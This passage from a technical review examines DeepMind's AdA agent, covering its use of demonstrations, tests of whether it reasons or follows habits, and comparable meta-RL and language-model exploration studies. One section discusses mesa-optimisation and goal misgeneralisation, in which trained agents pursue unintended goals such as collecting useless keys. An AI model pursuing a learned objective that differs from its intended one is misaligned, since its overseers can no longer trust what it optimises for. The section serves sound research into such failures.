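| "Navigation: hold up high" | A short, simple route | Improves |
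| "Navigation: find the cube" | A long, winding route | Does not improve |
| "Same signature: match colours" | One rule | Triggers the right rule at once, with a perfect score |
| "Same signature: destroy to protect" | Destroying one object before making another | Seems to forget the destruction |
| "Irreversible production" | Three rules | Plays optimally |
| "Same signature: three steps" | Three rules | Tends to recall only some of the rules |
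| "Small workstation" | Five rules | Tends to recall only some of the rules |

Demonstrations generally helped when the solution used one or two rules. With three or more, AdA tended to remember part of the sequence and then go back to experimenting, and it usually scored about the same as without a demonstration. "Irreversible production" was an exception, perhaps because the objects for the last rule were close together. By contrast, in "Small workstation", the teacher moved cleanly among the objects, but AdA knocked some out of place and then faced a situation the demonstration had not covered.

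AdA also missed requirements that were less obvious than which objects to bring together. In "Antimatter", the goal is for no black sphere to have a clear line of sight to a yellow sphere. A hidden rule destroys a black sphere and a yellow sphere when they touch. After the demonstration, AdA could trigger this rule, but Bauer and colleagues did not see it immediately hide the spheres from each other.

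*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* suggests that the demonstration of the long route in "Navigation: find the cube" may not have fit in AdA's memory. This explanation needs refinement, because a demonstration lasts one trial, or 300 steps at most, and a single layer of AdA's memory can look back exactly that far. Suppose the trials are 300 steps long and the teacher turned left at a fork on step 100. If AdA reaches the fork on step 100 of trial 2, the teacher's turn is 300 steps back and still directly accessible. If AdA arrives on step 130, the turn is 330 steps back, and AdA can recover it only if information has passed from one layer to the next. AdA may therefore lose track of a long demonstration because it falls behind the teacher, even though the whole demonstration was accessible when it took over.

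### Demonstrations by people

The teacher was a fine-tuned version of AdA, so its movements probably resembled AdA's own. Bauer and colleagues therefore also tried demonstrations by skilled human players on six tasks. They chose some tasks where the teacher's demonstration had worked, some where it had not, and some that the teacher could not solve.

After a person demonstrated the tasks, AdA came close to optimal play on "Navigation: hold up high" and "Object permanence: yellow cube", and scored higher than the demonstrator on both. Without a demonstration, it tends to take the wrong path in the yellow cube task. According to the study's project page, AdA reliably reaches the cube after a single demonstration.

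To do this, AdA must have related what it remembered to what it now saw. The avatar faces a random direction at the start of each trial, so repeating the person's actions one by one would usually lead somewhere else. AdA also reached the goal more efficiently than the demonstrator.

This is notable because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, AdA never had an expert's play in its memory during training. Even at the start, when it learned from a teacher, AdA chose the actions itself and the teacher only supplied target probabilities. Its way of learning from memory therefore works, at least sometimes, on experience that its own policy did not produce.

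A demonstration is still somewhat like AdA's training, because it resembles a first trial that went well. AdA often succeeds at its first attempt, so it has had a great deal of practice in continuing from an early success. The human demonstrations are stronger evidence than the teacher's that AdA can use unfamiliar play, but both successes that Bauer and colleagues describe involve finding the way to an object, and neither shows AdA learning a chain of hidden rules from a person.

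Human demonstrations did not help AdA on "Spacer tool", "Transform to transport" or "Navigation: find the cube with teaser", in which the cube is visible at first and then disappears. AdA had now experienced a solution to each task, so its remaining difficulty had to be in understanding the solution, remembering it or carrying it out. Bauer and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too far from the training tasks, and observe that human demonstrations gave AdA no new abilities.

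One explanation is that a demonstration can direct AdA to a skill it already has but can't teach it a new one. Pushing one object with another takes careful steering, which AdA may never have learned. This would not explain the failures on longer chains, where each step only requires AdA to bring objects together. AdA may fail there because it has to learn several rules from one trial. When it explores by itself, it can discover one rule, repeat it in the next trial and then look for another. Demonstrating the same chain in two or three trials before AdA takes over would show whether one demonstration is too few.

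### No test outside XLand

Bauer and colleagues describe the result of AdA's training as "a general in-context learning algorithm". Their tests support this for a large family of problems in which a player has to discover how familiar kinds of objects combine, even when the rules and terrain are new. AdA can also often use a solution that someone else has shown it. There is little evidence that its ability extends to long hidden chains, and AdA fails at tasks that require tools or temporary transformations, even with help.

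All these tests took place in XLand 2.0, with the same avatar, controls and physics as in training. Several two-player probe tasks imitate the kitchens of the video game *Overcooked*, but they use XLand's own objects and production rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports no test in another environment.

AdA could not play a different game without changes, because its inputs are specific to XLand. For example, the network translates each of the six numbers that encode a goal into a list of eight numbers learned in training. If someone added green cubes to XLand and gave AdA the goal of holding one, the code for green would have no learned meaning. AdA might fail for that reason alone, even if its way of exploring would have worked.

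A fairer test would keep the codes for goals and rules but change something AdA can discover by acting. For example, the researchers could make objects slide much further when the avatar pushes them, or swap the controls for turning left and right. AdA would then have to learn over a few trials what its actions do, as well as which objects to combine. If it did so with its weights frozen, that would be evidence that its in-context learning extends beyond the rules XLand's generator varied.

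## Is the agent testing hypotheses or following learned habits?

AdA may have learned in training to work out from evidence how a task behaves, or it may have learned routines that happen to suit XLand. If someone swapped its controls for turning left and right, its chances of recovering would depend on which it had learned. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues favour the first explanation. They call AdA's behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration" and write that their agents learn "conceptual exploration strategies", but they report no analysis of the network's internal activity to support this.

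### Three accounts of the same behaviour

AdA may track beliefs about the hidden rules by holding in memory something that works like a probability for each possible rule. Each outcome would then change these probabilities, including those of rules about pairs of objects that AdA has not yet tried.

A simpler possibility is that AdA follows learned search habits, such as trying untouched objects first, avoiding a pair that failed and repeating whatever brought reward. This would require AdA to remember what happened, but not to draw conclusions from it about other objects.

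AdA may also recognise patterns. All its training games came from one generator, so it could have learned which response usually works for a given arrangement of visible rules or a given first outcome. On familiar kinds of task, these learned responses could look just like reasoning about the rules.

Most of the published observations fit all three accounts. All three kinds of agent would try different objects in trial 1, avoid a fatal pair in trial 2 and take a shorter route in trial 3. In the four "Same signature" tasks, an agent cannot recognise the solution at the first step, but it could still recognise a pattern once two objects have vanished. Agents that use many past trials may be remembering only which pairs failed. AdA's first-trial scores are identical in episodes of one and eight trials, as expected if it follows habits that don't depend on how many trials are left, but few XLand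 tasks would give a belief-tracking agent a reason to behave differently in the first trial of a longer episode.

To separate the accounts, one needs a situation in which an outcome has consequences for pairs that the agent has not touched. Suppose a world contains four different objects, A, B, C and D, and the player sees these rules:

`touching(?1, ?2) → black cube`
`touching(?3, ?2) →`

There are 24 equally likely ways to match the three hidden objects to A, B, C and D. In trial 1, the player brings A and B together. The table gives the probability that each pair makes the cube. A mixed pair combines either A or B with either C or D.

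| What happened to A and B | A with B | C with D | Each of the four mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tried | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| They vanished and no cube appeared | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Nothing happened | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

If A and B vanish, they must be ?2 and ?3 in some order, so ?1 is C or D. That leaves four cases, and each mixed pair (one of A or B with one of C or D) makes the cube in one of them. If nothing happens, 16 of the 24 cases remain. C and D make the cube in four of these, and each mixed pair makes it in three.

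At the start of trial 2, all four objects are back. An agent with the habit of trying untouched objects first would bring C and D together in both situations. A belief-tracking agent might do so after nothing had happened, but never after A and B had vanished, because C and D then can't react with each other. AdA could also make the right choice through pattern recognition, if it had met this arrangement of rules often enough in training to learn to combine one of the vanished objects with an untouched one. Testing AdA on an arrangement that was rare in training would show whether it had learned only that response.

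The probe task "Wrong pair disappears, partial hiding" gives players this kind of information, since it hides only the input objects of its two rules. Bauer and colleagues plot AdA's last-trial reward on the task but not the order in which it tries the objects. Counting which objects AdA touches first in trial 2, over a few hundred episodes, would give better evidence of whether it tests hypotheses than the reward does.

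### A preference for the left path

The clearest published evidence of a habit comes from a pair of tasks with no production rules. In "Object permanence: yellow cube" and "Object permanence: black cube", the player has to reach a cube that is visible from the starting point. After a short walk the path forks, and by then the cube is out of sight. Both tasks have the yellow cube to the right and the black cube to the left, and they differ only in which cube is the goal.

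With few trials, AdA scores lower when the goal is the yellow cube. According to the project page for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA tends to explore only the left path for several trials and earns no reward. A map of its route shows it going to the black cube, a dead end in this task. One demonstration is enough to correct this.

A fixed preference in trial 1 would not count against belief tracking. An agent that has no idea which way to go has to choose somehow, and always starting on the left costs nothing on average. But AdA keeps going left after that path has failed. Let $p$ be its initial probability that the goal lies to the left, and suppose that a trip down the correct path still misses the cube half the time, which makes a generous allowance for clumsiness. After two fruitless trips, going left again is the better bet only if

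$$p \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 > 1 - p,$$

so $p$ would have to be above 0.8. A glimpse of the yellow cube at the start should push $p$ well below that. Nothing in the published description of the task generator favours the left either, so AdA is unlikely to have learned such a lopsided expectation from the frequency of its training tasks.

The effect of the demonstration strengthens the case for a habit. It shows that AdA can recognise the yellow cube as its goal, remember a route from one trial to the next and take the right-hand path. When there are only two paths, reaching the end of the left one without reward is almost as informative as succeeding on the right. AdA responded to the success but, for several trials, not to the failures. An agent would behave this way if it had learned to repeat rewarded actions but had learned much less well to avoid unrewarded ones.

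It is unclear how far this result extends to experiments with hidden rules. A failed walk is a less distinct event than two objects vanishing, and AdA may remember it less well. AdA is also at a disadvantage only in episodes with few trials, so it must eventually take the right-hand path. It may track beliefs poorly rather than not at all.

Bauer and colleagues describe the behaviour as a bias that AdA may have acquired in training. They point out that it could be a preference for black cubes or for objects on the left, which the two tasks can't distinguish. Swapping the cubes would show which it is, because AdA should then find the yellow cube easily if it prefers the left, but go right and fail if it prefers black cubes.

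### Tasks in which exploring destroys the reward

A habit of exploring hurts the player in two of the probe tasks. In both, the player earns reward from the first frame and can only lose it. In "Don't act", lifting or touching either of the two objects destroys that object and makes further reward impossible until the next trial. In "Don't peek", the player destroys any object it looks at, so the best strategy is to look at the sky.

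These tasks can help show whether AdA explores to gain reward or has learned to explore regardless. In a 20-second trial of "Don't act" with one unit of reward per second, an agent that stays away from the objects earns 20. If AdA touched an object after 4 seconds in trial 1 but earned 20 in trial 2, it would have learned from an understandable mistake. If it earned about 4 in every trial, it would either be exploring even when that doesn't help or be too clumsy to avoid the objects. Counting deliberate approaches separately from accidental bumps would distinguish these two explanations.

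"Don't peek" is a less clean test. Depending on which way it faces at the start, the avatar may destroy an object before its first move. Looking is also AdA's main source of information, so the agent can hardly discover the rule without breaking it.

Bauer and colleagues plot AdA's and people's rewards on both tasks, but don't discuss them. Their other observations suggest that AdA normally stops exploring once it no longer needs to, as in the later trials of "Wrong pair disappears" or after a demonstration of "Same signature: match colours". In both cases, though, AdA has seen a success it can repeat, and a habit of repeating successes would be enough to make it stop. In "Don't act", AdA receives reward without any successful sequence of actions to copy, and has to recognise that there is nothing to look for.

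Training may have prepared AdA for this, because some training tasks also started out solved. The curriculum would have chosen those tasks more often for as long as AdA kept getting less reward on them than it predicted.

### How a means could become an end

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) provide some of the terms needed to discuss why an agent trained only on reward would explore for its own sake. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one used in training.

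In most of AdA's training tasks with hidden rules, making discoveries and earning reward went together. A network that pursued discoveries for their own sake could therefore have earned nearly as much reward as one that pursued only reward, so training would have done little to favour either. The difference would show only in tasks where discoveries don't lead to reward.

An agent can go wrong in this way without searching internally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. They trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they had no use for.

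In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, Shah and colleagues (2022) showed DeepMind's language model Gopher several dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, Gopher often still asked a question before answering, such as what the value of a plain number was, because it had learned to ask questions as part of doing the arithmetic.

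Nobody has shown that AdA does anything similar. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* offers some reassurance, since it traces exploration in other agents to conditions that make it useful. Rentschler and Roberts trained agents on bandits and grid worlds with a strictly greedy objective, and the agents still learned to seek information. Agents trained without recurring structure in the environment, or without memory, did not. But because these conditions were changed during training, an agent that has already learned to explore could still keep exploring when it no longer helps.

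In their third manipulation, Rentschler and Roberts gave no credit during training for rewards that came much later, yet exploration sometimes survived. They attribute this to something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. Such an agent tries different options because it is unsure which is best, without valuing information. AdA's varied early attempts could have the same origin, which makes it harder to infer its motives from its behaviour.

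### Does learning in memory imply inner search?

Some researchers have taken in-context adaptation itself as a sign of mesa-optimisation, an argument first made about agents older than AdA. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), a DeepMind paper, proposed that meta-RL gives rise to a second learning algorithm within a recurrent network's activations. Some readers concerned with AI safety thought this looked like an optimiser that nobody had designed.

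Critics replied that the result follows from elementary theory. When an agent can't see everything that matters, its best action depends on what it has observed so far, so training will produce a policy that responds to its history. Calling this learning doesn't explain how the network does it. In the two-picture task described earlier, an agent could do fairly well by following a simple rule, without searching through plans. Nine times out of ten, it would choose the picture that gave the most reward on average over the last ten steps, and otherwise it would choose at random.

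Defenders of the hypothesis-testing view pointed to evidence that trained networks do more than repeat the last successful choice. In simple problems, the networks' memory comes to hold the counts a Bayes-optimal player would need, as Ortega and colleagues found with coin tosses. This is good evidence against the claim that the networks follow crude habits, but it doesn't show that they search. A network can map a belief directly to an action, just as an experienced card player may know the right move for a hand without working through the alternatives.

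A similar dispute followed *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), in which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a Transformer to predict the next action in recordings of other agents' learning. On new tasks, the Transformer's play improved from attempt to attempt with its weights frozen. In one set of tasks, the goal was on one square of a dark nine-by-nine room. Sceptics observed that the Transformer needed only a short rule to improve there, which was to go where an earlier attempt had ended in reward, or wander if none had. They would have been more impressed if the same network had learned a different kind of task from its memory, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

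In AdA's tasks, the recipe of returning to the place of the last reward doesn't help when the player must first make the goal object again, from the right materials and sometimes in the right order. A longer recipe that repeats the last combination of objects that led to reward, and otherwise tries a new one, might still be enough. So the objection to inferring search from scores also applies to AdA, even though its tasks are much more varied. Even if AdA did track beliefs accurately, that wouldn't make it a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

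### What DeepMind saw in AdA's predecessor

Stooke and colleagues were more cautious about the agents they trained in the original XLand. In one test, an agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, turned to look at them after about 10 seconds, and then rearranged them repeatedly. At around 50 seconds it stumbled on a correct arrangement, looked at it and stopped.

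The researchers suggest that this could be a "general heuristic *fallback* behaviour" for when the agent can't solve a task directly. The behaviour is more consistent with a habit of shuffling objects until something looks right than with a series of planned tests. The shuffling did end in success, though, and the agent recognised this even though these agents did not observe their reward.

In another test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor in a world without a ramp. It began to throw objects about. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have been looking for a ramp hidden under them, or may have learned to stir up its surroundings when it had no better option. One slab landed against the upper floor. The agent froze it with a device that these earlier avatars carried, and climbed up. Its estimate of future reward rose sharply when the pyramid came into view, which suggests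 that it recognised the lucky result but hadn't planned it.

Other failures resemble pattern recognition. When the researchers put a chasm in the way, agents fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained an inescapable area, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assumed they couldn't get trapped.

Stooke and colleagues also examined the agent's internal activity, which the AdA study did not include. They recorded activations from 30,000 episodes and fitted a Kohonen network to them, a map of reference points on which neighbouring points stand for similar activity. They then tested whether they could use the position on the map to predict facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding an object. They measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy when a fact is true and the accuracy when it is false. Guessing gives 50%, and they counted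 a fact as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%.

By this standard, the agent represented the passage of time, whether it was holding something and whether it was in a rewarding state. When a goal offered alternatives, the agent did not represent the state of all its relations, and the researchers infer that it attended mainly to the option it was pursuing. However, an 80% threshold on a two-dimensional map is a coarse test and may miss information that the agent represents in other ways.

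The original XLand had no hidden rules, so none of these facts concerns them. The comparable test for AdA would be whether its activations reveal which pairs it has tried and which remaining pairs could still make the goal object.

### Looking inside other agents

Later studies have also tested whether a network uses the information found inside it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no model of the game. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect concepts relevant to planning. They watched plans form inside the network, and when they altered the activations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

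The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning. The procedure strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. This is the kind of evidence for inner search that was missing from the disputes over in-context learning, and it shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a search. But a Sokoban player sees the whole board and the rules never change, so the agent Bush and colleagues studied was planning with what it already knew. To test a hypothesis, an agent has to plan how to find out something it doesn't know.

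Evidence from agents that learn in context is more mixed. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and a colleague trained a Transformer on navigation problems inspired by rodent experiments and analysed how it chose its actions. The Transformer computed intermediate results as it gathered experience, stored them in its memory and retrieved them to make decisions. This strategy differs from both standard types, which are learning the value of actions from reward and planning with a model. AdA's cache of past activations could also store intermediate results for later decisions. If it does, "beliefs" and "habits" may both be poor descriptions of what the network computes, even where one of them predicts its behaviour well.

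*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares plain RL² agents with agents that have extra modules for learning to predict. It tests them on tasks with a computable optimum, including two-armed bandits, and compares them using Mikulik and colleagues' method of translating between memory states. As the title indicates, prediction brings the agents' memory closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs. AdA's learned model does not predict what AdA will see, so AdA is under less pressure than the predictive agents to remember how objects behave when this doesn't affect reward in the next half-second or its value estimates.

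The Game of Hidden Rules, the test case in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is a closer match to AdA's situation. The player moves objects from a board into buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the player never sees. The experiment has two possible rules, both based on shape alone, although the objects also differ in colour and position. It tests whether an agent with frozen weights acts as if it has inferred the rule, and whether its activations contain features that correspond to the rule. The search for these features uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few components, which people may be able to interpret.

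With only two rules, even a clear match could still reflect a learned habit. One informative rejection may settle which rule is in force, so a feature that only records this rejection would look the same as a belief about the rule. AdA's tasks allow many more combinations, so a feature that tracked the probabilities in a case like the four-object example would be much harder to explain as a habit.

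### Experiments that would decide the matter

Some tests need only the existing agent and a record of which objects it touches. DeepMind's probe tasks include a pair, "Crafting tree, all rules visible" and "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut", that differ only in the second task's hidden rule. An agent that explores to learn something should touch objects outside the visible recipe more often when there is a hidden rule. An agent with a habit of trying untouched objects would do so equally often in both tasks. If it kept doing so in the last trial, after it had found a fast solution, it would be following the habit even though a discovery could no longer increase its reward.

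Testing whether the agent acts on beliefs or learned patterns requires new training runs, because it means changing how common certain rules are in training. For example, one group of agents could train on a set of games where pyramids destroy whatever they touch in 80% of the games, and another group on a set where they do so in 20%. Within each game, pyramids would be either always harmful or always harmless. Both groups would then play the same tasks.

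| Account | Before anything touches a pyramid | After a pyramid proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | The 80% group is more wary | No difference |
| Search habits | No difference | No difference |
| Pattern recognition | The 80% group is more wary | The 80% group stays more wary |

A Bayesian player should also begin from the frequencies it has encountered, so a difference at the start would not show irrationality. The hypothesis-testing and learned-habit accounts differ in how the agent responds when the task contradicts those frequencies.

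Researchers could run this experiment with little compute in XLand-MiniGrid, the two-dimensional relative of XLand. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the simulator can run thousands of worlds at once on a single graphics chip, and agents see only a small area in front of them, not the goal or the rules. The simulator stores the goal and rules, and the study uses them to compute the exact steps that solve each task, which serve as training targets in text form. The same information could provide the correct answers for a probe.

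Such a probe could be as simple as

$$\hat b = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + c),$$

where $h$ is the network's activity at the current step, $W$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the data, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers would train it to name the pair of objects that makes the goal object. If AdA tracks beliefs, the probe should give the probabilities in the four-object table, including zero for C and D after A and B have vanished. Keeping the probe simple matters, because a powerful one could calculate these probabilities itself from a bare record of events. A comparison with an untrained network would also be necessary, since Mikulik and colleagues found that even random networks can seem to match the optimal agent's memory.

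Even a successful probe would show only a correlation, a limitation of decoding that *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* also notes. A decisive test would change the belief and leave everything else alone. After A and B have vanished, a researcher could shift the activations until the probe decodes a belief that C and D probably make the cube. If the agent then brings C and D together, the belief guides its search. If it continues to try mixed pairs, the network may hold the information without using it to choose.

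This would be harder to do with AdA than with an agent that has a single hidden state. AdA can recompute a conclusion at every step from the moments stored in its cache, which would undo a change made only once. The researcher would have to repeat the change at each step, or find and edit the stored moment when A and B disappeared. But editing that moment would test something different, because an agent that merely avoids failed pairs also relies on it.

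## Do other agents trained across many tasks learn to explore?

DeepMind trained AdA to experiment by rewarding it over repeated trials in an environment designed for that purpose. Two years earlier, DeepMind had trained agents in much the same way in a different environment, and they learned almost nothing from one trial to the next.

### Stones and potions

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D game in which the player stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour, shape or value. A marker on the stone shows whether it is now worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into the cauldron.

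An episode consists of ten one-minute trials. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each colour of potion does to each kind of stone. It stays the same throughout the episode, and each new episode has one drawn from 167,424 possibilities. As in AdA's tests, the agents kept their memory between trials while their weights stayed frozen.

When a new trial begins in XLand 2.0, the same objects are back in their old places, so AdA can repeat whatever worked. In Alchemy, each trial has new stones and potions, and the player has to apply what it learned about red potions to a stone it may never have dipped before. This is easier because some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who sees a red potion enlarge a stone can infer that green potions shrink stones, without having used one. Conclusions like this about untouched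 objects would help to distinguish belief tracking from search habits in AdA.

The team trained two agents for 20 billion steps each. One used the learning algorithm IMPALA with a recurrent memory, and the other used V-MPO with a Transformer-XL, the type of memory AdA has. The table compares them with three hand-written players.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |
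| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| V-MPO agent | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry | 288.5 |

The random heuristic dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15, then moves on to the next stone. The ideal observer keeps track of which chemistries are still possible and searches for the best actions in the current trial. It scores within about four points of the oracle, so a good player can work out the chemistry while losing very few points. The V-MPO agent beats the random heuristic by less than 8% of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer.

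Poor vision or clumsy movement can't explain this. In a symbolic version of the game, which presents the stones and potions as lists of numbers and requires no movement, the V-MPO agent scored 155.4. Too little exploration can't explain it either, because the agent's dips revealed enough for an ideal observer to narrow down the chemistry. But the agent had gathered this evidence by accident and made no use of it. It used as many potions in trial 10 as in trial 1, while the ideal observer needed fewer.

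When Wang, King and colleagues added the current chemistry to the agent's input, its score in the symbolic game came very close to the ideal observer's. In another experiment they gave the network extra training targets, such as the number of potions of each colour on the table. The agent then approached the ideal observer's score in the symbolic game with no extra information at test time. So the network could learn from one trial to the next, but training on reward alone had not taught it to.

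The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure why AdA succeeded where these agents failed. AdA trained for five times as many steps, and a curriculum selected its tasks. The 3D Alchemy agents also had teachers at first, but these teachers had trained on a single fixed chemistry, so they could teach the agents to handle stones and potions but not to adapt to a new chemistry.

The games may matter as much. Careless play scores well in Alchemy, where the random heuristic gets half the best possible score without using memory. An agent that has learned to play this way has little immediate reason to change. In XLand, careless play scores worse because it can run into dead ends, and a player who finds a solution can repeat it for more reward. Training an agent like AdA in Alchemy would show how much its success depends on getting the same world back in every trial.

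### An open substitute for XLand

Researchers outside DeepMind can't easily check AdA's results. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) note in *XLand-MiniGrid* that XLand is not publicly available, and that most academic laboratories couldn't manage a five-week training run even if it were. AdA's weights would be of little use without the environment, because the network accepts only XLand's inputs.

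They therefore built XLand-MiniGrid, a free two-dimensional grid world that can simulate millions of steps per second on one graphics chip. In one of its tasks, a blue pyramid and a purple square turn into a red circle when they are next to each other, and the goal is to put the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the goal impossible to reach. The generator builds such tasks in much the same way as DeepMind's and has produced four sets of a million tasks each, plus versions of two of them with three million tasks each. Tasks in the easiest set have no production rules, while those in the hardest have up to 18.

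These tasks are harder to learn by trial and error than AdA's in two respects. Objects start each trial in new random positions, so an agent can repeat a successful combination but not a successful route. And in the standard experiments the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it also has to find out what it gets rewarded for.

The team trained an RL² agent with a plain GRU as its memory and tested it for 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks. Its scores were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. On the hardest set of tasks, they were still far from optimal after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA's. When the team left some kinds of goal out of the training tasks, the agent did much worse on those goals, even in the easiest set.

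These results are consistent with AdA's. A plain GRU also failed in DeepMind's comparison of memory designs, and this agent had neither a teacher nor a curriculum. Rutherford and colleagues later showed that a better choice of training tasks helps in this environment too. The published scores also add up all 25 trials, so they can't show how much the agent improved from one trial to the next.

Exploration may not be the main obstacle. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues trained another agent on 65,536 tasks with the goal and all the rules visible, so it didn't have to discover them. Its 20th-percentile score on new tasks was still close to zero. An agent that can't reliably complete tasks when it knows the rules will score badly even if it explores well.

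### Imitating other agents' learning

Algorithm Distillation trains a Transformer to predict actions in recordings of other agents learning. Laskin and colleagues had tried it in simple settings such as a dark room. To test it on harder tasks, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, recorded agents learning 28,876 XLand-MiniGrid tasks with up to nine rules. The recordings contain about 113 billion steps and 2.5 billion attempts, and took 50,000 GPU-hours to make. A smaller collection covers 10,000 tasks without production rules.

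A Transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on the smaller collection, improved from a score of about 0.28 to 0.4 on 1,024 unseen tasks. Training on the larger collection gave similar scores but faster improvement. The method therefore produced in-context adaptation, but it was weak and slow. The test lasted 500 attempts per task, compared with 13 trials in AdA's standard tests, and the final score was about 0.4, compared with the average of about 0.9 that the recorded agents had reached on their own tasks by the end of training.

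The Transformer also did poorly on tasks from its own training data that involved more than a few rules. The researchers conclude that it had not yet learned to solve its training tasks, and call for architectures that learn more from the same data. They also say a single pass through the larger collection was not enough. In a separate test, scores rose as the researchers increased the number of training tasks from 100 to 3,000.

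The length of the recordings may be another reason. Each recording in the larger collection covers 121,856 steps, or about 2,700 attempts of average length. The Transformer processes at most 4,096 steps at a time, which is 3% of a recording or about 90 attempts. An agent that learns slowly hardly changes over so few attempts, so the Transformer can predict the agent's next action quite well by continuing to play at the same level. The researchers had also pretrained the agents to get them through the harder tasks, so many recordings start with high scores and contain even less improvement to imitate.

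A second method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, failed even on tasks without rules. It learns to predict the best action in a situation, given a collection of past experiences from the same task in random order. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues traced the failure to hidden information, using a small game in which the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The agent learned to find both when its input included whether it already had the key, but otherwise it found only the key. Because the experiences were shuffled, it couldn't tell from them whether it already had the key and should look for the door.

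Both methods face the same kind of problem as AdA, with hidden rules, repeated attempts and frozen weights. But they learn by imitation and, unlike AdA, are not rewarded during training for early experiments that improve later attempts. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about AdA's method.

### Language models as experimenters

Language models have learned from vast amounts of text, including accounts of experiments and puzzles, so they might explore well without training on the task at hand. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024), and later extended the study to models from 2025.

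Their simpler test has objects of various colours and shapes, and the model has to discover which feature, such as the colour blue, brings a reward. A good player chooses each object to rule out as many possibilities as it can. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models did this almost perfectly. When the reward depended on a combination, such as blue and cube, most models did much worse, and GPT-4o was no better than random choice with more than seven colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the optimum throughout. The test involves exploration with hidden rules, but it gives the model only one trial, so it can't measure improvement over trials.

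The harder test was a text version of Alchemy, again with ten trials per episode. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the random heuristic and o4-mini did so by less, although neither had trained on the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. None of the four showed a statistically significant improvement over the ten trials. In Gemini's case this seems to be because it learned most of what it needed in trial 1, while the others started badly and stayed there. (With only ten episodes per condition, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.)

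Sawyer and colleagues then asked the models to summarise their observations after each trial. With summaries, every model except o4-mini improved significantly over the episode. The summaries added no new information, because the model's input already contained the whole history. Like the V-MPO agent, the models needed help to use evidence they already had. It isn't clear whether the summaries helped by recording conclusions or by giving the models more time to reason.

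A further experiment changed the chemistry after ten trials without telling the models. With summaries and some general facts about the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regained their earlier scores. Without this help, both models' scores fell sharply. GPT-4o had improved before the change but did no better than the random heuristic afterwards, so learning a set of rules and noticing that they no longer apply seem to be different skills. AdA never faced such a change, because XLand's rules stay fixed for a whole episode.

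These scores are no guide to what current models can do. Even within the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored no better than random play in the experiment with the changing chemistry, while its successor recovered fully. The models may also have read about Alchemy, which had been public since 2021. But telling Gemini 2.5 Pro the game's general principles raised its score slightly, which suggests that it didn't already know them all.

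### Training a language model on sequences of tasks

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can learn to explore through the kind of training that AdA received. It uses seven text-based games, including Hangman, Wordle and number guessing. A model plays ten rounds in a row with its weights fixed, and the rounds share a hidden pattern. In number guessing, the model has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. The hidden pattern is that the number in each round comes from a short list, such as 592, 781 and 926.

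Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. A player who knows the list needs at most two, because guessing 781 first shows which of the others to try next.

This isn't quite AdA's problem, because each round is a new task with something in common with the last, rather than another attempt at the same one. The four environments differ in how much a player can simply repeat:

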